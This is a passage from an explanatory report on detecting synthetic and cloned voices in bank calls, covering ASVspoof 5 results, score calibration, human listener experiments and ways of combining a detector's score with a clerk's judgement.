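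As a compromise, Kurnaz and colleagues kept a separate verifier and detector but jointly trained the layers that turn their outputs into scores, to minimize total weighted error. The a-DCF fell from 0.251 with ordinary fusion to 0.196. The equal error rate against spoofs fell from 11.9% to 7.6%, but the rate against ordinary impostors rose from 4.2% to 8.0%. In training, they treated an accepted spoof as twice as bad as an accepted impostor and assumed that spoofs and impostors were equally common. A bank that sees about a hundred human fraudsters for every machine voice, as Pindrop's 2024 figures suggest, would probably be worse off with this trade-off.

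Separate programs for speaker verification and spoof detection have the better record so far. The top entries in ASVspoof 5 all combined a speaker verification system with spoof detectors. Separate programs also let an institution retrain or replace the detector as new speech generators appear, without changing anyone's voiceprint.

### What ASVspoof 5 found

The ASVspoof contests grew out of a conference session in 2013. The 2015 edition tested detectors on synthetic and converted speech, and the 2017 edition on replayed recordings. The 2019 edition added speech from neural networks, and the 2021 edition added the effects of transmission and compression.

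Earlier editions of the ASVspoof contest used about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions. The fifth used English audiobook readings by nearly 2,000 people, who recorded themselves with their own equipment. Its training set contains spoofs from eight speech generators, and its evaluation set contains 16 attacks that entrants had not seen. For the part of the contest that includes speaker verification, the evaluation set holds about 101,000 genuine and 396,000 spoofed recordings. The organisers passed many of these through the kinds of compression used in telephone and internet calls. They counted 54 participating teams in 2024 and 53 in their full results, *ASVspoof 5*, published in 2026.

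Entrants could compete under closed rules, which limited detectors to the contest's own training data, or open rules, which allowed outside data and pre-trained networks. The table gives each system's lowest a-DCF across all thresholds.

| System | Rules | a-DCF |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' speaker verification alone | – | 0.687 |
| The same, fused with a baseline spoof detector | Closed | 0.681 |
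| Organisers' single model | Closed | 0.574 |
| Best entry | Closed | 0.281 |
| Best entry | Open | 0.076 |

The baseline detector contributed almost nothing, although its design had done well in earlier editions. Tested alone, it had an equal error rate of 29%, compared with 8.6% for the best detector under closed rules and 2.6% for the best under open rules.

Chen and colleagues had the best combined system under both sets of rules, so their entries show what outside data changed. Because their speaker verification system used the same training data each time, nearly all of the improvement must have come from the spoof detector. Under open rules, they added the pre-trained network, spoofs from the 2021 contest and their company's own data, and combined 12 detectors instead of four.

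Pre-trained networks are hard to test fairly because their training data may include recordings later used to build the test. The ASVspoof 5 organisers barred networks trained on speakers or recordings in the evaluation set. In later experiments by Kurnaz and colleagues, a pre-trained network cut the equal error rate against spoofs from 21.1% to 7.6%. But its training data included Multilingual LibriSpeech, the source of ASVspoof 5's genuine speech, so some of that improvement may come from the overlap.

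Under open rules, the detector by Chen and colleagues had an equal error rate below 3.5% on 15 of the 16 attacks, but 9.6% on the remaining one, which used the publicly available cloning program YourTTS. A criminal can pick the generator that works best, so a buyer should ask for a detector's worst result on easily available generators as well as its average.

Older generators were sometimes harder to detect than newer ones. Under closed rules, the hardest attack for most entrants was MaryTTS, an older program that joins snippets of recorded speech. The detector by Chen and colleagues had an equal error rate of 32% on it, probably because none of the eight generators in the training set worked by joining snippets. With outside data, the rate fell to 2.1%.

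Recordings were also harder to classify at the narrow bandwidth of traditional telephone lines than at the wider bandwidth of many internet calls. The hardest were those compressed with Encodec, which uses a neural network. Under open rules, the median detection cost among the better half of entries was 0.26 for Encodec and below 0.2 for every other kind of compression.

The contest's recordings still differ considerably from calls to a bank. Its speakers read books aloud in English, whereas people who ring a bank hesitate, interrupt and talk over traffic noise. The organisers also simulated the telephone network instead of placing calls.

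### Unfamiliar speech

A detector in use will have to handle voice generators, microphones and phone lines that its developers never saw. To measure how this affects detection, the ASVspoof organisers invited the teams behind the five best open-rules detectors to run them, unchanged, on older collections of recordings, and four teams agreed. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings.

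| Test recordings | Lowest equal error rate | Highest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone and internet calls | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed media | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from online video and social networks | 6.9% | 14.7% |

Detectors pick up features of the collection they trained on that are missing from other collections. The 2015 spoofs came from generators about nine years older than the newest in ASVspoof 5, yet error rates on them were around three times as high, so generators improving faster than detectors can't be the only cause.

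More varied training data helps only up to a point. The organisers trained another detector on different combinations of contest data and tested it on 14 collections. Training on ASVspoof 5 alone gave an equal error rate of 15.2% on all the test recordings together. Adding the 2015 data reduced it to 12.7%, but adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.1%. Error rates also varied widely between collections. The best version had an error rate of 2% on the recordings of celebrities and politicians, but no version got below 21% on Codecfake, a collection of speech from neural compressors.

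Results from WildSpoof, a 2026 contest on speech recorded outside the studio, show the same problem in complete systems. Farhadipour and colleagues trained their detector on SpoofCeleb, and their system had an a-DCF of 0.04 on that corpus's evaluation set (lower is better). In the final test, which covered several corpora, it scored 0.41 on ASVspoof 5 and 0.33 on a collection from 2022. Two other teams scored 0.04 and 0.03 on ASVspoof 5, but 0.23 and 0.25 on the 2022 collection. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM Tasks* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of its jointly trained system, entered in the same contest, scored 0.05 on the evaluation set that entrants could use during development and 0.22 on the final one.

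The low error rates that Neural Defend lists for commercial detectors come from ASVspoof 5, a public dataset that any vendor can use for development. A bank can't infer from them how the same products would perform on its own phone lines with its own customers. All the ASVspoof contests have also used English, and the organisers warn that a detector trained well on English may perform worse in a language it has not been trained on. An institution that serves callers in Welsh or Spanish needs a separate test for each language.

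### When a score can be used in a cost rule

The threshold of −log *β* works only for scores that are log-likelihood ratios. A score of 2, for instance, must mean that the recording is about 7.4 times as probable if the voice is genuine as if it is spoofed.

The winning detector in ASVspoof 5's open category ranked recordings very well but did not meet this condition. Its detection cost was 0.075 when the organisers chose the best threshold afterwards, using the correct answers. At the threshold they had fixed in advance, its detection cost was 1.0, the same as accepting every recording. With *β* at 1.9, the fixed threshold was −0.64, and the detector's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so it accepted every recording. In the organisers' 2024 results, 15 of the 34 systems in that category did no better than accepting every recording at the fixed threshold.

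The repair was easy in this case because the scores looked like probabilities. The organisers replaced each score *p* with log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which greatly reduced the cost at preset thresholds. On the new scale, a threshold of −0.64 corresponds to a probability of 0.34.

A detector's probability also depends on how common spoofs were in training, so it is still not a likelihood ratio. The ASVspoof 5 training set has 163,560 spoofed recordings and 18,797 genuine ones. A detector trained on those proportions would give a recording with no evidence either way about a 10% probability of being genuine. Tan and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from the detector's output for that class. Chen and colleagues give more weight to the rarer class during training, which has a similar effect.

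The more general method fits a straight line on labelled recordings:

calibrated score = *w₀* + *w₁* × raw score

The constants *w₀* and *w₁* are chosen to make the calibrated score behave as much like a log-likelihood ratio as possible. This linear calibration doesn't change the ranking of recordings, so it can't help a poor detector separate them better. One ASVspoof team that calibrated its scores this way had a detection cost of 0.138 at the fixed threshold, compared with 0.094 at the best threshold chosen afterwards.

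Researchers measure calibration with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises confident mistakes. A genuine recording with score *s* incurs a penalty of log₂(1 + e^(−*s*)), and a spoofed one log₂(1 + e^*s*). The measure is the mean of the two classes' average penalties. A detector that gives every recording a score of 0, and so provides no evidence, gets exactly 1. A single genuine recording with a score of −10 incurs a penalty of about 14. In the jointly trained system of Kurnaz and colleagues, calibration reduced the spoof detector's figure from 7.08, much worse than no evidence, to 0.37. The speaker verification figure barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.83.

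Calibration holds only for speech like the recordings used to fit it. When Kurnaz and colleagues tested ordinary fusion on YourTTS clones, the best possible threshold gave an a-DCF of 0.47, but the threshold set on development recordings gave 0.62. Few institutions have enough confirmed spoofs to fit the calibration line on their own calls, so most would have to generate test spoofs and play them through their own telephone system.

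### Signs that a detector is failing

It is tempting to watch the average score across all calls, but that would miss the most important failure. Even at the earlier estimate of 40 machine-voice frauds in 100,000 calls, the average would hardly move if a new generator made all 40 score like genuine callers. A visible shift in the average nearly always means that something has changed for the genuine callers. These signs are more informative:

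- **Missed frauds with good scores.** Staff should look up the detector's score for every fraud they confirm later. One high score may be chance, but several in a month suggest a generator that the detector can't recognise.
- **Drift on a fixed set of tests.** When a new speech generator comes out, the institution can make samples with it, send them through its own lines and compare their scores with those of older spoofs. If the new scores overlap with those of genuine callers, the detector needs retraining, whatever its contest results were.
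- **More flags on confirmed customers.** A sudden rise often points to the line or the handset. The ASVspoof organisers note that neural compression can leave traces in genuine speech like those in spoofs, and that neural speech enhancement might do the same. A software update on a popular phone could therefore make thousands of honest callers look synthetic.
- **Flags that cluster.** If one language, phone network or handset accounts for most of the flags, the detector is probably reacting to that and not to synthetic speech.
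- **Scores outside the calibrated range.** If many calls get scores that were rare in the recordings used for calibration, the fitted line no longer says anything reliable about them. The institution should stop using those scores in its cost rule until it has fitted the line again.

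## What human listeners can tell

A detector can fail for weeks before an institution notices, and until then the clerk who takes the call is the only check on the voice. The clerk can try to judge whether the speech is synthetic, or whether the voice is the account holder's. In experiments, listeners are mediocre at spotting synthetic speech, and a good clone usually fools them about who is speaking.

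### The same game in 2021 and 2026

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports the largest experiment on spotting synthetic speech, and is also the source of the reference detector in the cost examples above. Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong, of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, put a public listening game online. In each round, players could listen to a clip of English speech as often as they liked before choosing "real" or "fake". The game then showed the right answer and a detector's classification. Half of the clips were genuine. The rest came from 138 speech generators, and the game favoured generators that had fooled earlier players. Müller and Choong dropped anyone who had played fewer than five rounds, which left 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people.

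Müller and Choong copied the design from *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021), in which 472 people played 14,912 rounds with speech from 13 generators. Between the two games, accuracy on synthetic clips barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so players in 2026 mistook more than a third of the real clips for fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the traces of synthesis as well as before but have come to distrust real speech.

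The paper's figures suggest that players also got worse at telling synthetic clips from genuine ones. In 2021, players said "fake" to 72.9% of synthetic clips and 27.3% of genuine ones, a gap of 45.6 points. In 2026, they said it to 71.2% and 35.9%, a gap of 35.3 points. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more synthetic clips too. Instead, they caught about the same share while calling more genuine clips fake. Better generators probably explain much of the decline.

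The genuine clips had also changed. In 2021 they came from the ASVspoof 2019 contest. In 2026 they came from an audiobook reader, a collection of speech found online, and ASVspoof 5, whose volunteers recorded themselves at home. Noise or a cheap microphone may have made some of these real voices sound artificial. The players also chose to take part, and nobody knows how many played both times. Some of the fall in trust may therefore come from differences in the recordings and the players rather than a change in the public.

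Some generators were much harder to recognise than others:

| Source of the synthetic clips | Share that players recognised |
|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% |
| Language models that produce speech piece by piece, as chatbots produce text | 65.9% |
| Older networks that turn a sequence of letters into a sequence of sounds | 75.4% |
| Flow-matching models, which turn random noise into speech | 76.8% |
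| The attacks in ASVspoof 5 | 85.9% |

The 71.2% average is therefore too high for a bank. Commercial services are easy to use, so criminals and honest customers' agents are more likely to use them than research systems from several years ago. The contest attacks, which researchers usually use to grade detectors, were the easiest for people to detect.

The detector in the 2026 game was right 94.5% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 83.7% on the language models. Part of its training data was public, like the game's clips, so it may do worse on a bank's calls. Müller and Choong describe its accuracy as stable since 2021, when it was 95.5%. But Müller and colleagues warned in 2021 that a detector with 95% accuracy was relying on a flaw in the contest data, where the length of the silence around the speech revealed whether it was fake. After they trimmed the silence, a detector and the players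 differed by only about 10 points on an average generator and mostly struggled with the same generators.

Practice helped a little. In 2026, accuracy was 67.0% in players' first five rounds and 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, and it levelled off after about 20. Players who did badly may have given up sooner, which would exaggerate the gain. In 2021, accuracy rose from 67% to 80% after the first ten rounds and then stopped rising. People who rated themselves as computing experts did about 4 points better than everyone else in 2026, while age and being a native English speaker made no clear difference.

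### Cues that mislead listeners

In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English or Mandarin and asked them to explain their answers. In each language, every clip was either one woman's real voice or a synthetic imitation of it. People who heard one clip at a time correctly identified 73.0% of the synthetic clips and 67.8% of the genuine ones. Listeners mentioned pauses, intonation and pronunciation, and gave the same reasons whether they were right or wrong. Neither replaying a clip nor spending longer on the task helped.

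Mai and colleagues also played five synthetic examples to half of the listeners beforehand, which raised their scores by less than 4 points on a scale that gave more weight to confident answers. Nobody told the listeners whether they had answered correctly, and they did no better on the last of their 20 clips than on the first. The players in the online games, who got the answer after every round, did improve.

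In *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, a larger study by Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), 1,212 Americans each judged 20 clips from one of three public collections. Accuracy was 73%, but it varied a good deal between collections. Listeners tended to answer "human". With three people's votes pooled for each clip, they recognised 77% to 97% of the genuine clips and 62% to 76% of the synthetic ones.

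Many listeners said they believed a computer could not produce a convincing accent, though an Irish voice made one of them doubt this. Others took breathing as proof of a person, or trusted a clip because they could hear someone laughing in the background. But generators can produce accents and breathing, and anyone can add background sounds. When listeners mentioned breathing or similar signs of life in a synthetic clip, they were wrong more often than right. They also attributed flaws to innocent causes, such as a poor microphone or a newsreader's flat delivery. They did best when they noticed odd speed, stumbles or poor sound quality.

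Background noise is no more useful for detecting newer clones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs to copy 220 speakers. Listeners mentioned background noise 79 times when describing their methods, but the amount of noise had no significant effect on their performance.

The cues listeners use to identify AI voices are also unreliable in scam calls. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), researchers played listeners 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some spoken by people and some by machines. Average accuracy was below chance. Listeners relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current generators can imitate, and they often judged the human recordings artificial.

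### Recognising a person

A clone may sound like the right person and still sound slightly artificial. Barrington and colleagues tested separately how well people judge who is speaking and whether the voice is real. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener always said "same". When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener said "same" 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was 11%.

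Another 300 people heard single clips and said whether each was real or synthetic. They correctly labelled 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. A fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones. So a clerk comparing a caller with a recording of the account holder would be fairly good at catching an ordinary impostor but poor at catching a clone.

There is little evidence on whether people who know the account holder well, such as a manager at a private bank, are better at detecting a cloned voice, and most of it is discouraging. Mai and colleagues recount a 2020 fraud in which a Hong Kong bank manager took a call from a cloned voice that he recognised as a company director he had dealt with. The caller wanted $35 million, and the manager sent $400,000 before he realised that something was wrong. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect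 Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, describe an earlier experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a professor known to their listeners, who identified the clone correctly only 37% of the time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* reports that listeners caught about 72% of synthetic political speeches, even though most people have heard politicians' voices often.

Familiarity may even help the fraudster, because it makes the listener think of the person. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) reports that people often recognised the speaker behind a cloned voice, which can happen even when they are only modestly better than chance at hearing that the speech is synthetic. However, the clone did not bring back their whole impression of the person, and a known voice gives the listener a stricter standard for comparison.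 Somebody who knows the account holder may notice a phrase that person wouldn't use before noticing a flaw in the sound.

Direct comparison helps listeners detect synthetic speech. When Mai and colleagues played a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence side by side, listeners picked out the synthetic one 85.6% of the time. A bank clerk can't make this comparison, because the bank doesn't have a recording of the customer saying the words the caller has just said.

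### Speech that is only partly synthetic

A fraudster can also splice synthetic words into a genuine recording. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, tested whether people could find such splices and whether outside signs of trust changed what they heard. Their 47 listeners, all native English speakers in the United States, acted as moderators for a fictional social network. Each heard 20 clips with street or room noise added: five genuine, five wholly synthetic and ten that mixed the two. They marked any stretches that sounded artificial and could replay the clips as often as they liked.

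Erscoi and Kinnunen told some listeners in writing that they were evaluating a promising new voice technology, and others that an attacker was targeting the network's users. They showed some listeners pleasant pictures before the clips and others unpleasant ones. They also labelled a random half of the clips as coming from a verified source.

None of the three reliably changed how much synthetic speech listeners found. Listeners marked about 3 points more of it on clips without the label, but that difference could be due to chance. They spent about half a minute less on labelled clips. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, and all the listeners knew they were looking for synthetic speech. A reassuring label might matter more to someone who hadn't been warned.

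Listeners scored 96.4% on genuine clips and 8.3% on wholly synthetic ones. The scoring divided each clip into windows of a fifth of a second and compared them with the listener's marks. Unmarked windows counted as "authentic", so a listener who marked nothing would have scored 100% and 0%. People marked very little, so the scores partly reflect the design of the task and not just how well people can tell real speech from synthetic speech.

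Listeners did better on the mixed clips, marking 29.3% of the synthetic windows and 11.4% of the genuine ones. They could probably compare the synthetic speech with the genuine speech in the same clip, as Mai's listeners could with paired sentences. Even on the wholly synthetic clips, which they rarely marked, they rated the voice as more mechanical and less clear than genuine speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen infer that a listener can sense something is wrong without acting on it.

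### Why some listeners trust and others doubt

The next table compares the main experiments. The second column shows how often listeners caught synthetic clips, and the third shows how often they doubted real people. The last column shows how well they could tell the two apart, with 0 meaning they were guessing.

| Experiment | Synthetic clips judged synthetic | Genuine clips judged synthetic | Gap in points |
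|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2021 game | 72.9% | 27.3% | 45.6 |
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | 73.0% | 32.2% | 40.8 |
| Warren and colleagues, votes of three people | 62–76% | 3–23% | 39–73 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 32.6% | 28.2 |
| Gohsen and colleagues | 63% | 30% | 33 |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026 game | 71.2% | 35.9% | 35.3 |

Listeners in the 2026 game and in Mai's study tended to judge clips synthetic, as they were more accurate on synthetic clips than on genuine ones. Listeners in the studies by Warren, Barrington and Gohsen tended to judge clips genuine.

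Instructions account for some of this. Mai and colleagues think their briefing made people suspicious by telling them to expect synthetic clips. Warren and colleagues deliberately avoided the word "deepfake" and asked whether a clip was human or computer-generated. Even so, a few of their listeners wrote that they expected a trick. The wording can't explain everything, because Barrington's instructions used the word "deepfake" and those listeners still leaned towards trust.

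The proportion of synthetic clips also matters, especially when listeners learn the answers. Half of the clips in the online games were synthetic, so a player who kept answering "real" soon found out that this was a mistake. Warren's listeners never learned the answers, so they could keep assuming, as people reasonably do in daily life, that a voice belongs to a person.

People also judge each voice against the others they have just heard. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, using 40 recordings of real people. They first mixed the recordings with 40 generic synthetic voices, which ElevenLabs had made without copying anybody, and 50 listeners called 81% of the real voices human. Then they mixed the same recordings with 40 clones, which were better fakes, and a new group of 50 called only 62% of the real voices human.

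Trust in real voices apparently fell between 2021 and 2026, but Müller and Choong's 2026 players also heard better synthetic voices than the 2021 players did. Lavan's result suggests that this alone would make them doubt real ones. Müller and Choong favour the explanation that the public has become more sceptical of recorded speech, but the dates of the studies don't support a steady rise in suspicion. Lavan collected her data in October 2024, well after Mai's study, and her listeners leaned towards "human" in both of these experiments. To find out how much the public has changed, somebody would have to run the 2021 game again with the 2021 recordings.

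Listeners could also barely tell Lavan's clones from real people, calling 58% of the clones human and 62% of the real voices. When another 50 people heard all 120 voices together, they judged 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and 39% of the generic voices to be human. However, Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, which took away some of what makes real speech sound real.

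An honest customer's agent may well use a generic voice, while a criminal who wants to pass as the customer will use a clone, which is harder to detect. Clerks who judged callers by ear would therefore notice the honest agent more often than the criminal. They might not distrust the agent's voice, though, since Lavan's listeners rated generic voices as slightly more trustworthy than human ones.

### From the laboratory to the call centre

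None of these studies tested clerks handling real customers' requests. The closest is a listening test for *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), in which 1,145 people imagined working in a bank's call centre and had to spot abnormal calls. They knew from the instructions that some callers would be machines, including one that sounded very much like a person. They judged recorded sentences, with no customer waiting for an answer.

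Real clerks hear very few spoofs. A clerk who takes 50 calls a day on 240 days a year takes 12,000 calls. At the 2024 rate implied by Pindrop's figures, that clerk would hear a fraudulent machine voice about once in five or six years. At the rough estimate for the end of 2025, the clerk would hear about five a year. A clerk who judged callers as the 2026 players judged clips would suspect more than 4,000 genuine customers a year. No clerk would keep that up for long, and most would stop suspecting anybody. They would then be right about nearly all real callers but miss most of the clones.

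Erscoi and Kinnunen's experiment may therefore be a better guide than the online games. Their listeners had to act to register a doubt, and doing nothing counted as trust. A clerk is in the same position, because acting on a doubt means interrupting a customer, which risks causing offence and lengthening the call. A clerk also rarely learns which calls were fraudulent, and listeners who were not told the right answers did not improve.

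Clerks may not be listening for synthetic speech. For *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), researchers showed people videos without telling them to look for fakes, and the viewers were right 51% of the time. In another study that used clips from the same collection but warned viewers, accuracy was 66%. These were separate experiments on video, so they give only a rough idea of how much a warning helps. Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, also cite research in which warnings made people more likely to reject authentic clips without helping them spot fakes.

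Pasternak's own results show how much harder it is to detect a fake voice without a picture. The 31 hearing participants watched videos and caught 90.3% of those in which only the sound was fake. They could compare the voice with a face and moving lips, which a clerk on the telephone cannot do.

Telephone sound probably also makes synthetic speech harder to detect. Warren's listeners wore headphones, and most of the other clips were fairly clean. Telephone lines cut off high frequencies, where Müller and colleagues say signs of synthetic speech often appear. A clerk can also blame a bad line for anything odd, and Warren's listeners readily found innocent explanations even when the sound was good. Until somebody measures how much accuracy people lose on a real line, any estimate is a guess.

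Clerks also have to listen while doing other work. Gohsen and colleagues tested whether a second task makes it harder to tell real voices from clones. Thirty people listened to real and cloned newsreaders, and for half of the clips they also watched digits on a screen and pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Accuracy was 66% with the digits and 68% without, which is not a significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, but the digit task is much easier than finding a customer's policy, typing a new address and remembering the security procedure. With 30 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Accuracy on the clones varied much more from person to person during the digit task, so some clerks may do far worse than average.

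A clerk has an advantage over a laboratory listener because most test clips lasted a few seconds, while a call lasts minutes and the clerk can ask questions. Barrington's listeners judged longer clips and unscripted speech more accurately, and she and her colleagues suggest asking suspicious callers open-ended questions to keep them talking. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% on scripted clips and 77% on unscripted ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Mai and colleagues found almost no benefit from longer clips, but theirs lasted only 2 to 11 seconds. Open-ended questions seem worth trying, but an agent built on a language model can answer them too.

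Training can correct false beliefs more easily than it can improve hearing. Staff should know that a machine-generated voice can have a regional accent, breaths, hesitations and background noise, and that a real customer can sound flat or robotic. Practice clips are an inexpensive way to train staff if they learn the answer each time, and the online games suggest that about 20 clips give most of the benefit. Warren and colleagues warn against teaching staff to treat flaws in the sound as decisive. Staff might then catch more clones, but they would also turn away more real customers.

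## Combining the machine's score with a person's judgement

A bank that runs a spoof detector while its clerks take calls gets two assessments of each voice, and it needs a rule for when they differ. With the same detector and the same listener, one simple rule would refuse 2% of genuine callers and another would refuse 39%.

### Five arrangements

1. The bank refuses if either the detector or the clerk flags the call. A spoof has to fool both to get in, but a genuine caller has to satisfy both. This suits requests where a fraud costs far more than an annoyed customer, such as a large irrevocable transfer.
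2. The bank refuses only if both flag the call. Few genuine callers suffer, but a spoof needs to fool only one of the two. Small, reversible requests can tolerate that.
3. The detector decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. A centre with many calls and few trained reviewers might choose this, provided the detector's scores are well calibrated.
4. The detector advises and the clerk decides. This fits calls that a clerk has already answered, and decisions that somebody may have to justify later.
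5. The clerk decides and passes doubtful cases to the detector. This makes sense if the bank pays for each recording it checks, or may not analyse every call. It depends on clerks noticing when they ought to doubt a voice.

The phone system rules out some ways of combining a detector's score with a clerk's judgement. Warren and colleagues point out that if an automated menu answers first, a detector can score the caller and end the call before any clerk hears it. If a clerk answers at once, the detector can only run alongside the clerk, who makes the final decision. *SENTRY* (2026) presents a design for network hardware that scores each call as it arrives, then logs it, challenges the caller or drops the connection.

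### A worked example

In the 2026 listening game from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, the detector was wrong on 5.5% of clips. Players accepted 28.8% of synthetic clips and rejected 35.9% of genuine ones. This example assumes that the detector errs equally often on synthetic and genuine clips. It also assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the person's, so a synthetic clip the detector missed is no more likely than any other to fool the person.

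If the bank refuses a call when either the machine or the person flags it, it accepts only 0.055 × 0.288 = 1.6% of spoofs. But it also refuses 39.4% of genuine callers, because the machine and the person both accept only 0.945 × 0.641 = 60.6% of them. If the bank refuses only when both flag the call, it refuses 0.055 × 0.359 = 2.0% of genuine callers but accepts 32.7% of spoofs, because both flag only 0.945 × 0.712 = 67.3% of them.

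The last two columns give the detection cost, which is *β* times the false rejection rate plus the false acceptance rate. One column uses the ASVspoof contest's *β* of 1.9, and the other uses the *β* of 0.099 from the earlier large-transfer example.

| Rule | Genuine callers refused | Spoofs accepted | Cost at contest weights | Cost for a large transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 5.5% | 5.5% | 0.16 | 0.060 |
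| Person alone | 35.9% | 28.8% | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Refuse if either flags | 39.4% | 1.6% | 0.76 | 0.055 |
| Refuse only if both flag | 2.0% | 32.7% | 0.36 | 0.33 |

With the contest's weights, adding the person gives worse results under both rules, because both treat the two verdicts as equally informative. A player is only about twice as likely to call a spoof fake as to call a real voice fake, whereas the detector is about 17 times as likely to flag a spoof as to flag a real voice.

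If the detector's threshold is fixed, as it may be in a product the bank can't adjust, "refuse if either flags" beats the detector alone when *β* is below about 0.12. "Refuse only if both flag" beats it when *β* is above about 7.7. When *β* is above about 34, accepting everyone does better still.

A bank that can move the threshold should compare adding the clerk with making the detector stricter. If the detector's scores for genuine and spoofed speech follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold suited to the large transfer would refuse about 19% of genuine callers and accept 1% of spoofs. The cost would be about 0.03, roughly half the cost of adding the clerk.

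The person's opinion is still evidence, and the bank can add it to the detector's score, weighted by its accuracy. On the logarithmic scale of the calibrated score, a player's "real" adds ln(64.1 / 28.8) = +0.80, and a "fake" adds ln(35.9 / 71.2) = −0.68. At a *β* of 1.9, the system accepts calls that score above −0.64. The listener can therefore change the outcome only when the detector's score lies between −1.44 and 0.04. The bank can skip the person outside that range, which gives the boundaries for the third arrangement.

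Under the same bell-curve assumption, about 4% of genuine calls and 7% of spoofs fall in the range. Asking a person about those calls lowers the cost from 0.150, the lowest the detector achieves alone, to 0.138, a saving of about 8% before paying the reviewers. This estimate may be too optimistic, because clips that are hard for the detector may also be hard for the reviewer.

### If both miss the same spoofs

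The weakest assumption in this example is that the detector and the clerk make errors independently. Under "refuse if either flags", the false acceptance rate is the detector's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed spoofs that the clerk also accepts. If that share is 50% instead of 28.8%, the false acceptance rate rises from 1.6% to about 2.8%. If the clerk accepts every spoof that the detector misses, the rate reaches 5.5%, and the clerk adds only false rejections.

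A moderate overlap is enough to reverse the ranking for the large transfer. If the share is 50% and false rejections don't change, the cost of "refuse if either flags" rises from 0.055 to about 0.067, above the detector's 0.060. Adding the clerk's check stops being worthwhile once the share passes about 39%.

Criminals can also make both checks fail together more often. Someone who tries several speech generators and keeps the one that gets through is selecting speech that fools both, even if the two checks err independently on an average spoof.

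### Spoken challenges

*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on combining human and machine checks for speech. It deals with an impostor who talks live through a program that changes his voice into the customer's. It proposes asking the caller for something these programs do badly, such as whispering a sentence or speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth.

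They tested 20 of these spoken challenges. A hundred people recorded 18,600 clips, and a voice converter called FreeVC turned them into 1.6 million imitations of the other participants. A program then gave each clip a degradation score, the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- whether the speaker failed to perform the task;
- how many of the words a transcription program lost;
- how unnatural the clip sounded, according to a program that predicts listeners' ratings.

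The bank needs no earlier recording of the customer, so it could use the method on callers who never enrolled a voiceprint.

The program's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so 50% means guessing. It scored only 56.0% on ordinary sentences but averaged 88.7% on the ten best challenges. It scored 98% on speaking over instrumental music, 97% on cupping the mouth, 92% on whispering and 51% on clapping. Holding the nose failed instead because checkers recognised the task in only 43% of the genuine recordings.

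For the human test, Mittal and colleagues kept only good-sounding fakes that a speaker verification program had matched to the target, and mixed them with an equal number of genuine clips. They told 91 people that the machine was right 87.7% of the time. Each person judged a clip, then saw the machine's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers also calculated what would happen if the machine's answer replaced the person's whenever the machine's confidence was higher. They scaled the machine's confidence so that people kept 56% of the decisions.

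| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 72.6% |
| Person, after seeing the machine's verdict | 79.4% |
| Whichever is more confident | 84.5% |
| Machine alone | 87.7% |

Accuracy rose each time the machine had more influence on the decision, and was highest when the machine decided alone. Mittal and colleagues describe the results as people and machines complementing each other, which is fair only in comparison with people working alone. They kept people in control partly because a wrongly dropped call can't be recovered, unlike a wrongly filtered email, which stays in a folder.

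It is hard to explain why accuracy on clips without a challenge rose from 52.2% for people alone to 88.4% under the confidence rule, when the machine could barely separate plain speech in the full collection. The pattern holds without those clips, with accuracy over the ten challenges averaging 74.6% for people alone, 80.8% with advice and 83.7% under the confidence rule.

A challenge takes the caller about six seconds, and most participants said they would be willing to do one. But playing music needs a second device, so somebody calling on their only device couldn't do that challenge. The researchers did not test commercial generators such as ElevenLabs, and they note that the thresholds would need adjusting for people with speech impediments. A challenge also detects only the voice converter, so an honest customer who speaks through a synthetic voice could fail every challenge, and so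 could an authorised agent.

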